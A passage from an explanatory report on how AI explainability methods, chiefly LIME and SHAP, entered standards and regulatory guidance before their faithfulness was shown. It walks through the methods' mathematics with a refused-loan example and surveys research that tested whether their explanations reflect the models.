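# Explainability standards as a precedent for interpretability standards

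## What standards are and what it means to explain an AI system

An AI system is explainable to a given audience if that audience can understand the reasons for its behaviour. Banks, hospitals and public authorities use models that nobody can understand by reading them, and researchers have developed methods for explaining what these models do. Two of these methods, LIME and SHAP, moved from research papers into official guidance within a few years, before anyone could show that their explanations were faithful, meaning that they correctly reflected why a model produced its output.

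Mechanistic interpretability, a newer line of research, explains neural networks by their internal workings, and some researchers now propose using its findings as evidence in audits. Whether it will enter official documents before it is proven to work, as explainability did, depends partly on the type of document, since "standard" can mean anything from a glossary to a test that a product can fail. It also depends on what counts as an explanation.

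### Who writes the documents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a measurement institute within the US Department of Commerce. It does research, publishes frameworks and sends experts to standards committees, but it is not a regulator. NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) describes the federal government as one participant among many in a standards system that the private sector leads.

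Most international standards on AI come from ISO/IEC JTC 1, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its subcommittee for AI is SC 42. Each country takes part through its national standards body and has one vote. SC 42's European counterpart is JTC 21, which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in 2020. It adopts international standards where they fit and writes its own where EU law requires something else.

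JTC 21 is drafting standards that the European Commission requested from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to support the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. The two organisations missed the August 2025 deadline. NIST's list of the requested subjects includes transparency, human oversight and accuracy, but has no separate entry for explainability. Outsiders find the drafting hard to follow, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request to the Commission to make it more transparent.

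Regulators, such as data protection authorities and financial supervisors, enforce the law and publish guidance on how they interpret it. The guidance is not itself binding, but a bank has good reason to follow it because the regulator can investigate the bank.

### How much force a document has

The table lists the documents from weakest to strongest. "Participating members" are the national bodies that have agreed to work actively on a committee.

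| Document | Who issues it | What approval takes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research report | Researchers, or an institute such as NIST | The publisher's own review | Informs |
| Guidance | A regulator or other public body | The body's own decision | Advises, without binding |
| Technical Report (TR) | An ISO/IEC committee | A simple majority of participating members voting | Informs; may not contain requirements or recommendations |
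| Technical Specification (TS) | An ISO/IEC committee | Two-thirds of participating members voting | May contain requirements; voluntary |
| International Standard | ISO and IEC | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | Voluntary, though laws and contracts can refer to it |
| Harmonised standard | A European standards organisation, at the Commission's request | Adoption, then the Commission's review and citation in the EU's Official Journal | Voluntary, but gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance with the law |

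The order is only approximate in the middle. A regulator's guidance can quickly change what a bank does, while a Technical Report from an international standards body may have no effect.

The ISO/IEC document on explainability, TS 6254, is a Technical Specification. The rules for this type of document are in the new edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026). A committee may choose a Technical Specification when its subject is still under development, or fall back on one when a draft International Standard fails its vote. The draft specification goes to an eight-week ballot, in which abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted.

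A Technical Specification can pass with a vote that would reject an International Standard. Suppose only participating members vote, with 16 approving and 8 objecting for technical reasons. The Technical Specification passes because two-thirds of the 24 members approve. An International Standard would fail because a third of the votes are negative, and the limit is a quarter. The Directives also allow competing Technical Specifications with different technical solutions, as long as none conflicts with an existing International Standard. ISO says Technical Specifications are for immediate use and for collecting feedback, and that they may later become International Standards.

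All these committees work by consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus shows that the members find a text acceptable. Experiments are needed to show whether a method in the text works, and the voting rules do not require any.

The review period has recently changed. The 2024 rules for JTC 1 required a committee to review a Technical Specification within three years of publication to see whether it could become an International Standard (ISO/IEC, 2024). They also recommended confirming it only once and keeping it for no more than six years. SC 42 published TS 6254 in September 2025, so its review would be due by September 2028 under those rules.

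The new edition came into force on 5 October 2026 and uses "stability dates", the dates until which users can expect a document to stay unchanged. A first edition may have a stability date up to five years away, each later confirmation may add up to twelve years, and there is no maximum lifetime. Stability dates replace the old reviews from 1 May 2027, according to a circular from ISO (2026). A committee can still revise a document earlier, but the new rules drop the three-year deadline, so a list of AI methods could stay unchanged for five years or more. CEN and CENELEC have kept the three-year deadline for their own Technical Specifications, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Types of Deliverables*.

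Harmonised standards rank highest because of their legal effect. Authorities presume that a provider who follows one meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission calls such standards voluntary but "decisive for legal certainty". This presumption begins only when the standard is cited in the Official Journal, not when the standards body adopts it, according to the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates the adoption of one standard, EN 18286, to 12 July 2026. The Commission checks a standard's substance against the AI Act before citing it, according to its *General FAQ*.

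### Four kinds of standard

The strength of a document's legal effect does not determine how demanding its requirements for an explanation are.

Some standards define vocabulary. The basic one for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, which covers concepts and terminology. Vocabulary matters here because different communities use the key terms differently. NIST uses "explainability" for information about how a system makes its decisions, and "interpretability" for enabling people to understand how to act on its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the word in a third sense, to mean understanding what happens inside the network.

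Other standards list methods. ISO/IEC (2025) summarise TS 6254 as a description of approaches and methods that "can be used to achieve explainability objectives", with guidance on where each applies. Such a list helps engineers learn what methods exist, but a method does not have to pass any test of faithfulness to be included. A firm can still truthfully write that it uses a method from an ISO/IEC document, and a customer may well take that to mean more than it does.

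A process standard prescribes what an organisation must do, such as assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep records. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, and EN 18286 are process standards. An auditor can find a bank's procedure for producing, approving and filing explanations in order even if every explanation on file is wrong about the model.

The most demanding kind of standard sets a test with a pass mark. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) gives an example from medicine, a European Commission specification for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. It fixes the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, which metrics the manufacturer records, and the thresholds the product must exceed, which leaves little to dispute. This works because a laboratory can establish by other means which blood samples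 carry the virus. For an explanation of a large model, there is usually no known correct answer to compare it against, which is the main obstacle to setting a pass mark for faithfulness.

AI has few standards of this sort. Of the 28 projects that SC 42 had published by June 2024, NIST counted three that focused on measurement, which is only a step towards setting a pass mark. Pouget and Zuhdi attribute the shortage to the technology. Engineers can check each component of ordinary software against its specification and then validate the whole. They cannot check a machine-learning system part by part in this way, so its developers must rely on testing its behaviour, and good test results may not carry over to new situations. Standards committees therefore tend to settle for standards on governance, transparency and human control. The shortage also has a political cause. The people who write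 standards at CEN and CENELEC are reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they feel they lack both the expertise and the authority.

Some requirements can be tested without showing whether an explanation is good. IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out five measurable levels of transparency. One of its requirements, which Pouget and Zuhdi quote, is a function that gives the user "a brief and immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity". An assessor can trigger the function and time the reply, but Pouget and Zuhdi note that researchers still disagree about what makes an explanation good.

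NIST's 2024 plan sorted topics by readiness for standardisation and put techniques for interpretability and explainability in the last group, "needed, but requiring significant foundational work". How useful the techniques are, and for what purposes, was still an open empirical question. The plan also warned that a standard written before the science is ready may turn out unhelpful or even technically incoherent. Yet its appendix lists TS 6254 as a draft already before the committee. A list of methods requires much less settled science than a pass mark does, so the draft conflicts with the warning less than it appears to. Still, it shows that drafting can start well before the foundational work is done.

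### What it means to explain a refused loan

Suppose a woman who earns €34,000 a year applies to her bank for a loan. The bank's model gives her 571 points, below the cut-off of 600, so the bank refuses. It explains in a letter that her income is too low for the amount she wants.

She and the loan officer both find this believable. An analyst at the bank then reruns the application with an income of €44,000, and the score rises to 574. With the original income and a different postcode, it rises to 618. The letter was plausible because it fitted what people expect of a lending decision. But it was not faithful, since income had almost nothing to do with the result. (Changing one input at a time is a crude check, as inputs can also act in combination, but it is enough here.) The faithful explanation, that she was refused because of her postcode, would be unwelcome to everyone involved, especially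 the bank's lawyers.

The applicant and the loan officer had no access to the model, so they compared the letter with their own idea of lending and could not have caught the error by reading more carefully. For the same reason, a survey that finds customers satisfied with their explanations measures plausibility but not faithfulness.

An explanation of this refusal is a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants, and the two can differ without either being wrong. Over a year of applications, missed payments might affect scores far more than anything else, while postcode matters only in a few districts, including the applicant's. She needs the local explanation to contest the decision or to know what to change. A supervisor looking for discrimination needs the global one, and has to check how the bank produces it, because an average over thousands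 of local explanations can hide the effect of postcode in those few districts.

The bank could also have used a model simple enough to read. A scorecard, for example, might start everyone at 500 points, add 60 for an income above €30,000, add 50 for three years in the same job, and subtract 40 for a recently missed payment. The applicant earns more than €30,000, but she changed jobs last year and recently missed a payment, so she gets 520. She can see that three years in the job would bring her only to 570, and that she would also need a clean record to reach 610. The card is the whole calculation, so it faithfully explains both her score (a local explanation) and how the model scores everyone (a global one).

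Readable models also have limits. A card with 400 lines is too long to be readable in practice. An explanation can also be faithful to the model when the model's data is wrong. If the credit bureau recorded the missed payment by mistake, the card still correctly explains the refusal, even though the refusal is unjust.

If the bank's model combines thousands of decision trees, or is a neural network, there is no card to read. The bank then needs a post-hoc explanation, which comes from analysing the model after training. LIME and SHAP produce a type called feature attribution, which gives each input feature, such as income or postcode, a number for its contribution to the score. Unlike the card, these explanations can be wrong about the model, because the procedure that generates them is separate from it.

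Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the explanation in the network's internal representations and computations. They search its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) for patterns that represent a concept. They also search for circuits, the parts of the network said to carry out a particular behaviour. They then alter these internals and see whether the output changes. In the loan case, they might look for a pattern that represents the applicant's neighbourhood and test whether the refusal depends on it. Their explanation would usually still be post-hoc and, like the bank's letter, could be plausible but wrong.

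## How LIME and SHAP explain a decision (2016–2017)

Researchers at the University of Washington developed both LIME and SHAP and published them about a year apart. With either method, a bank's analyst who can run the model can estimate how much each fact in the refused applicant's form contributed to the decision. The analyst chooses how far from the application to look when using LIME, and what to put in place of a missing fact when using SHAP. Either choice can change the numbers, and the applicant will not see it.

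### LIME fits a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means it works on any model. A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks almost straight. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behavior near that case.

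One of their examples is a classifier that sorts messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain why it put a message under "Atheism", LIME takes five steps:

1. Delete random words from the message, over and over, to make thousands of altered copies.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability it gives for "Atheism".
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original message.
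4. Fit a linear model that predicts those probabilities from which words are present, using no more than a fixed number of words, such as ten.
5. Report the weights of the linear model. A word with a positive weight pushed the message towards "Atheism", and a word with a negative weight pushed it away.

For photographs, patches of similar pixels take the place of words, and LIME greys patches out instead of deleting them.

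Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as a single minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

- x is the case to explain, and f is the model that classified it.
- g is a candidate explanation, which comes from a family G of simple models. In the paper, G contains linear models.
- πₓ is the closeness weight from step 3. It defines the neighbourhood of x.
- L measures how unfaithful g is to f in that neighbourhood. For each altered copy, LIME squares the difference between the two models' outputs and multiplies it by the copy's weight, then adds up the results.
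- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In the paper it is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more.
- "argmin" means the g that makes the sum smallest. That g is the explanation, ξ(x).

Solving this exactly would take too long, so LIME first selects K words with the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, and then fits their weights by least squares.

This formula measures faithfulness only within the neighbourhood that πₓ defines. The analyst sets the size of the neighbourhood by choosing the width σ in the weights, πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the original x and the altered copy z. When σ is small, only copies close to x count, but as σ grows, distant copies come to count almost as much as near ones.

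### How the neighbourhood changes the answer

A model with one number as its input is enough to show the effect. Let the model be f(x) = |x|, which turns negative numbers positive, and let the case to explain be x = 1. This is a simplification, because LIME as published switches words or image patches off instead of moving a number up and down.

An analyst who samples at 0 and 2 gets outputs of 0 and 2, and a line through those points has slope 1. This matches the model's behavior at x = 1, where a small increase in the input raises the output by the same amount. An analyst who samples at −2 and 4 gets outputs of 2 and 4, and the line has slope 1/3. These samples lie on either side of zero, where the model changes direction, so the line averages a falling stretch and a rising one. It also gives a value of 3 at x = 1, where the model's output is 1.

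LIME normally draws both near and far samples, and σ sets their relative weights. With all four samples and the weights above, the slope is 1.00 for σ = 1, 0.63 for σ = 2 and 0.40 for σ = 10. The reported importance of the input falls by more than half, even though the model and the case stay the same.

No width suits every purpose. The loan applicant may want to know whether earning another €1,000 would help, which calls for a narrow neighbourhood. But a model built from decision trees changes its score in jumps, so a very narrow neighbourhood may contain no jump, and the explanation would then give income a weight of zero. A wide neighbourhood would mix her case with those of people who earn three times as much.

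Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits. If a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The chosen vocabulary also cannot express some behaviour. For example, listing which patches are present cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. That would reveal a poor fit but not a badly chosen neighbourhood. In the two-sample example, each line passes exactly through its own samples, so both explanations would get a perfect score.

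### The first evidence for LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models whose predictions they could already explain. They trained readable models, logistic regression and decision trees, to classify reviews of books and DVDs, and built them so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME found over 90% of the words that the models had used. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to small models, but the result does not carry over easily to large ones. The test also did not measure whether LIME gave the words the right weights.

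Their demonstrations with people were probably more persuasive. The discussion-group classifier was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" group. On a fresh collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. People recruited online, with no training in machine learning, then improved the classifier by reading LIME's explanations and marking words for removal.

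In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten trusted the classifier at first, and three still did after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible reason for the predictions rose from 12 to 25.

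These experiments show that LIME can help a developer find a flaw. A developer who suspects that a model relies on snow can test it on photographs of wolves on grass, so a wrong explanation wastes an afternoon. The refused loan applicant has no similar way to test an explanation of the refusal.

### SHAP divides the score among the features

In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), Lundberg and Lee argued that several existing explanation methods had the same underlying form. They developed the argument in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and named their own method SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The LIME and SHAP groups knew each other's work, and the LIME paper thanks Lundberg for discussions.

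LIME and SHAP both explain a model's output as a sum of a base value and one number for each input feature. The total equals the output or comes close to it. Lundberg and Lee showed that six methods, including LIME, produce explanations of this kind, then turned to game theory for the best way to choose the numbers.

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide the winnings of a group among players who contributed unequally. In SHAP, the players are the input features. The winnings are the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. For any group S of features, v(S) stands for the score that one would expect on knowing only those features of the applicant. With M features in all, the share of feature i is:

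φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in the group. The first bracket is the proportion of all feature orders in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when feature i joins the group. In other words, SHAP reveals the features one at a time, measures how much the expected score changes when it reveals feature i, and averages that change over every possible order.

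Lundberg and Lee used an example of this in a user study. Three men take a quiz and together earn $1 for each correct answer by the highest scorer. The first man gets five right, the second four and the third none, so they earn $5. If the first man joins before the second, he adds $5 and the second adds nothing. If they join in the reverse order, the second man adds $4 and the first adds $1. On average, the first man contributes $3, the second $2 and the third nothing.

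The people in the study were asked to divide the money, and their divisions were much closer to SHAP's than to the rival methods'. They knew the rules of the quiz, so they could judge the division. But their agreement shows only that people find SHAP's division fair in a game with three players, and a credit model may have hundreds.

### What the theorem guarantees

Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP's way of dividing the score is the only one of the additive kind with three properties:

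- **Local accuracy:** the base value and the attributions add up exactly to the model's output for this case.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is missing from the case gets an attribution of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not go down.

LIME does not have all of these properties, because its weights are set by rule of thumb. SHAP therefore had a mathematical argument that LIME lacked, and Lundberg and Lee called the theorem a strong incentive for methods of this kind to use SHAP values.

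The properties are weaker than they may sound to a customer or an auditor. Local accuracy ensures that the features' contributions add up to the right total, but there are many ways to divide that total among them. Missingness applies only to features missing from the case, and does not cover features that are present but that the model does not use. The theorem also holds only for a given way of filling in missing features, which the analyst has to choose.

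### How SHAP fills in missing features

To work out v(S), the analyst has to run the model using only the applicant's features in S. Most models cannot run with blank fields, so SHAP fills the blanks with values from other applicants and averages the results. The two main rules for choosing these values are the independent rule, which draws them from applicants in general, and the correlated rule, which draws them only from applicants who match this one on the features in S.

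Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the correlated rule. That rule is hard to compute, so they offered the independent rule as an approximation for cases where the features are unrelated.

A model with two features illustrates the difference. Suppose x1 is 1 for applicants who have held their job for three years, x2 is 1 for those who have held their bank account for three years, and both are otherwise 0. The score is 10·x1, so the model ignores x2. In the bank's data, x2 always equals x1, and each is 1 for half of the applicants. The applicant has 1 for both, so her score is 10. The average score is 5, so SHAP divides the 5-point difference between the two features.

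| Features known | Expected score, independent rule | Expected score, correlated rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| x1 only | 10 | 10 |
| x2 only | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The rules give different expected scores only when x2 alone is known. Under the independent rule, the analyst fills in x1 from all applicants, half of whom have x1 = 1, so the expected score stays at 5. Under the correlated rule, the analyst fills in x1 only from applicants with x2 = 1, all of whom also have x1 = 1, so the expected score is 10.

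Two features can be added in two orders, and each order counts for half. Under the independent rule, x1 adds 5 whether it comes first or second, and x2 never adds anything, so the attributions are 5 and 0. Under the correlated rule, whichever feature comes first adds 5 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are 2.5 and 2.5, even though the model never uses x2.

Both answers add up to 5, and both satisfy Lundberg and Lee's three properties. An applicant who received the second answer might reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the model had counted her bank account in her favor. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses almost the same example to argue that the correlated rule can mislead when features are closely related.

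The independent rule has a different weakness. To fill in x1 at random while keeping x2 = 1, the analyst has to run the model on applicants with x2 = 1 and x1 = 0, and the data contains none. This does no harm here because the model is so simple, but a complicated model has learned nothing about such applicants and could output almost anything for them. An attribution under the independent rule may then partly reflect the model's outputs for kinds of applicants that never appear in the data.

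Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right rule depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and reset up to ten of them, in that order, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the independent rule for the ranking. That makes sense, because changing a feature that the model ignores cannot change its output.

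The correlated rule did better in a study of gene activity in leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the correlated rule recovered more of the 40. Spreading credit across genes that are active together helps here because a biologist wants to learn about the disease and has little interest in one particular model.

For the refused applicant, this favours the independent rule, but a supervisor might want both. If a bank has removed ethnicity from its model but kept postcode, the independent rule correctly gives ethnicity zero credit, which could be falsely reassuring. The correlated rule can give ethnicity some credit and so reveal that postcode is standing in for it, although Chen and colleagues note that simpler checks for correlation can do the same.

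Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two rules agree in general only if the features are independent. Income, age, postcode and years in a job are not independent. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method of this kind makes assumptions, and they propose a checklist for reporting those assumptions with the results. A bank that writes only "we used SHAP" has not said which rule it used, and that choice can determine whether a feature gets half of the credit or none.

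### From formula to software

The formula covers every possible group of features, and the number of groups doubles with each added feature, so thirty features make more than a billion groups. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed a shortcut called Kernel SHAP. Like LIME, it runs the model on a sample of the groups and fits a weighted linear model to the results, but it uses different weights.

The new weights depend on how many features are known, not on closeness to the case. With four features, a group of one known feature gets the same weight as a group of three, and each gets twice the weight of a group of two. SHAP therefore has no σ to set, and the main discretionary choice is instead how to fill in missing features.

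Lundberg and his collaborators later added a fast method for models made of many decision trees. The *shap* package description calls this method exact, meaning it computes the Shapley values without sampling error. Being exact in this sense does not establish which way of filling in features is right.

### Why practitioners took them up

Both methods need only to query the model. The LIME software's instructions, as reproduced by the open-source index Ecosyste.ms, require only a function that takes a case and returns a probability for each class. A bank can therefore explain a model it bought from a supplier and cannot inspect. This is common, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority. Suppliers had provided a third of the AI applications in use, and 46% of the firms said they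 only partly understood the AI they used.

The explanations are also short enough to be convenient. Ribeiro and colleagues limited their length because nobody can take in thousands of weights, and in one of their user studies each explanation listed six words. A loan officer can read such a short list at a glance, and a lender that must explain why it refused a loan can copy the top few items into a letter.

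The software was free from the start. Ecosyste.ms dates the LIME code to March 2016 and the SHAP code to November 2016, before the main SHAP paper came out. Both licences allow commercial use, and an analyst can install SHAP with one command. SHAP's fast version for decision trees suited banks particularly well. In the Bank of England's survey, the most common type of model was gradient boosting, which usually combines many small decision trees and made up 32% of all applications.

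Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 users of post-hoc methods why they had chosen theirs. Respondents could give several reasons, and the most common were ease of use or good documentation (52.9%) and popularity (47.1%). Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research and testing, and 44.1% said they had not known how to check the quality of their explanations. Most respondents worked at universities, so the figures may not hold for banks. But if academics choose a method because it is popular, a busy risk department would probably be no stricter. Because popularity attracts more users, a method with an early lead can also keep it without new evidence that it works.

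### How widely people use them

SHAP was more widely used than LIME early on. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that feature importance was the most common kind of explanation in the organisations it covered, and that Shapley values were the most common way to measure it. The main users of explanations were the engineers who built the models, followed by experts such as loan officers.

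By 2024, 81% of the firms using AI in the Bank of England's survey had some explanation method. Feature importance, a general ranking of the inputs, was the most common at 72%. SHAP followed at 64%, and the Bank gave no figure for LIME. More than half of the firms used three or more methods.

LIME has remained more popular in research and in work with text than elsewhere. Of the 15 language-processing specialists interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP and seven LIME. *Explainable AI in healthcare* covers 36 medical studies, of which about 21 used SHAP and 11 used LIME. Scientists also use SHAP to form hypotheses about nature. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found 56 papers that used explanation methods this way, 39 of them with SHAP. That share is probably too high, because "SHAP" was one of the search terms and "LIME" apparently was not.

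Downloads of the SHAP package are still growing. ClickHouse's *shap* (2025) page showed 7.5 million in a month and 301 million in total, and by May 2026, 30-day downloads had reached 12.3 million. These figures overstate the number of users, since download counts may include automated software builds and copies between servers, according to PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to shap*. When Ecosyste.ms checked the LIME code in 2025, its last update was from July 2024.

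Researchers have meanwhile turned to other methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Only 18% were mainly about feature attribution, while 31% were about concept-based explanations and 19% were about mechanistic interpretability, with some overlap between categories. Of the 34 users they surveyed, 70.6% had used feature attribution and 11.8% had used mechanistic interpretability.

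## Tests of whether the explanations are faithful (2018–2026)

The first tests of LIME used small models whose workings the researchers already understood. From 2018, other researchers tested LIME, SHAP and related methods on models that nobody could interpret directly, and by the end of 2022 they had published most of the evidence against these methods. Researchers still dispute how faithful the explanations are, mainly because large models have no known correct explanation to compare them with.

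### Small changes to the input (2018)

If two loan applicants are almost identical and get almost the same score, one would expect their explanations to match. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, tested LIME, SHAP and five other methods for this. For each case x, they searched nearby cases z for the one that made the following ratio largest:

L(x) = max over z near x of ‖E(x) − E(z)‖ / ‖x − z‖

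E(x) is the explanation of x, written as a list of attributions, and the double bars give the distance between two lists of numbers. Suppose two applications are 0.1 apart. In one, income has an attribution of 0.5 and postcode 0.1, and in the other, income has 0.1 and postcode 0.5. The explanations are then 0.57 apart, so the ratio is 5.7.

On a toy dataset, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear model, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. In another test, researchers made a barely noticeable change to a photograph of a bull mastiff. The classifier's probability for the breed fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to the output, looked very different. Methods that query the model with altered inputs, such as LIME and SHAP, were generally less stable than methods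 that use the model's gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes).

No value of L counts as a pass, so the study could only rank methods against each other. A high value is not always a fault, because two applicants on either side of a jump in a decision-tree model may get similar scores for different reasons. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. A developer debugging a model may want to see all its quirks, while someone who wants to learn about the world needs an explanation that leaves them out.

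### Randomising the model (2018)

A few months later, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presented a test that doesn't require a known correct answer. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Everything a neural network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same cannot be explaining what the network learned. In a companion test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

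Maps made from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed, so both methods passed. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. People may have found them convincing because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird". According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, the failing methods had done well on other measures.

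Integrated Gradients adds up gradients on the way from a blank image to the real one. The bird remained visible in its output after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, a change that someone looking at the picture would have missed.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP. Passing their test shows only that an explanation depends on the model in some way, since a program that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass. Failing it may depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided BackProp passed.

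### Deleting features (2018–2021)

Most measures of faithfulness rely on deletion. The analyst takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, removes them from the case and runs the model again. If s is the model's score for its answer and R is the set of top features, two common measures are:

- comprehensiveness = s(full case) − s(case without R), where a large drop is good
- sufficiency = s(full case) − s(R alone), where a small drop is good

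Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give opposite results for the same explanation. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has missed a payment or lives in a certain district, and an applicant meets both conditions. The explanation lists only the missed payment. If the analyst deletes the missed payment, the model still refuses because of the district, so comprehensiveness is zero, the worst result. If the analyst keeps only the missed payment, the model still refuses, so sufficiency is also zero, which is the best result. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on whether a reason has to be necessary for the refusal or only sufficient. Sarpong and Commey list several more measures that are not equivalent to each other.

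Deleting features can also produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, such as an application with no income or a photograph with grey patches, and the score may drop for that reason. To address this, Hooker and colleagues (2018) proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which also deletes the top features from the training data and trains a new model. If accuracy falls a lot, the features mattered. But the new model can make up for a lost feature with a similar one. If years in a job and years with a bank always match, a model trained without the first will do just as well with the second, even if the original model used only the first. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) adds the practical objection that people often need explanations of models they cannot access, let alone retrain.

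Researchers can avoid these problems by testing on models simple enough to read, as LIME's inventors did. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method on two such models, logistic regression and naive Bayes. LIME's explanations were the most accurate but also the least stable, so stability is a poor substitute for faithfulness. These tests are hard to extend to large networks, because the full explanation of a large network's output is the calculation itself, which is too long to read. Every shorter explanation leaves something out, and there is no agreement on what it may omit.

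### Rudin's case for readable models (2018–2019)

If nobody can check a model's explanations, a bank could instead use a model that needs none. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019) argued for using such models in areas like medicine and criminal justice. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin wrote. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

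An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in such data, so a model that uses only those two can produce the same pattern. The explanation "The program rates you as high-risk because you are black" could therefore predict the scores well even if COMPAS did not use race to calculate them. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

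Rudin called it a myth that readable models are less accurate on structured data with meaningful features, which is what most loan applications contain. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy much more. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Complexity also makes input errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per defendant, and if clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error.

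Rudin's argument about accuracy is stronger than her argument that explanations must be wrong. The latter rules out only a short explanation that stands in for the model in every case. The statement "With a different postcode you would have scored 618" is true even though it leaves out nearly everything about the bank's model. Rudin also saw an obstacle that research could not remove: companies can charge for a secret model, but hardly for three rules that anyone can copy.

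### Shapley values as explanations (2020)

SHAP seemed less exposed to this criticism because it was based on a theorem. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues accepted the theorem but questioned whether a fair division of a score is what people want from an explanation.

One of their problems concerns duplicate features. Suppose a model gives 40 points to applicants who have both a high income and a long time in their job, and none to anyone else. Half of the applicants have a high income, half have a long time in their job, and the two are unrelated. An applicant with both scores 40 against an average of 10, and SHAP divides the 30-point difference equally, 15 each. The analyst then adds years with the bank, which always match years in the job. Under the correlated rule for filling in missing features,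 income gets 16.7 points and the two duplicates get 6.7 each. The model's scores have not changed, but income now ranks first instead of tying. If one of the duplicates were a protected characteristic, an audit's results would depend on which columns the auditor included.
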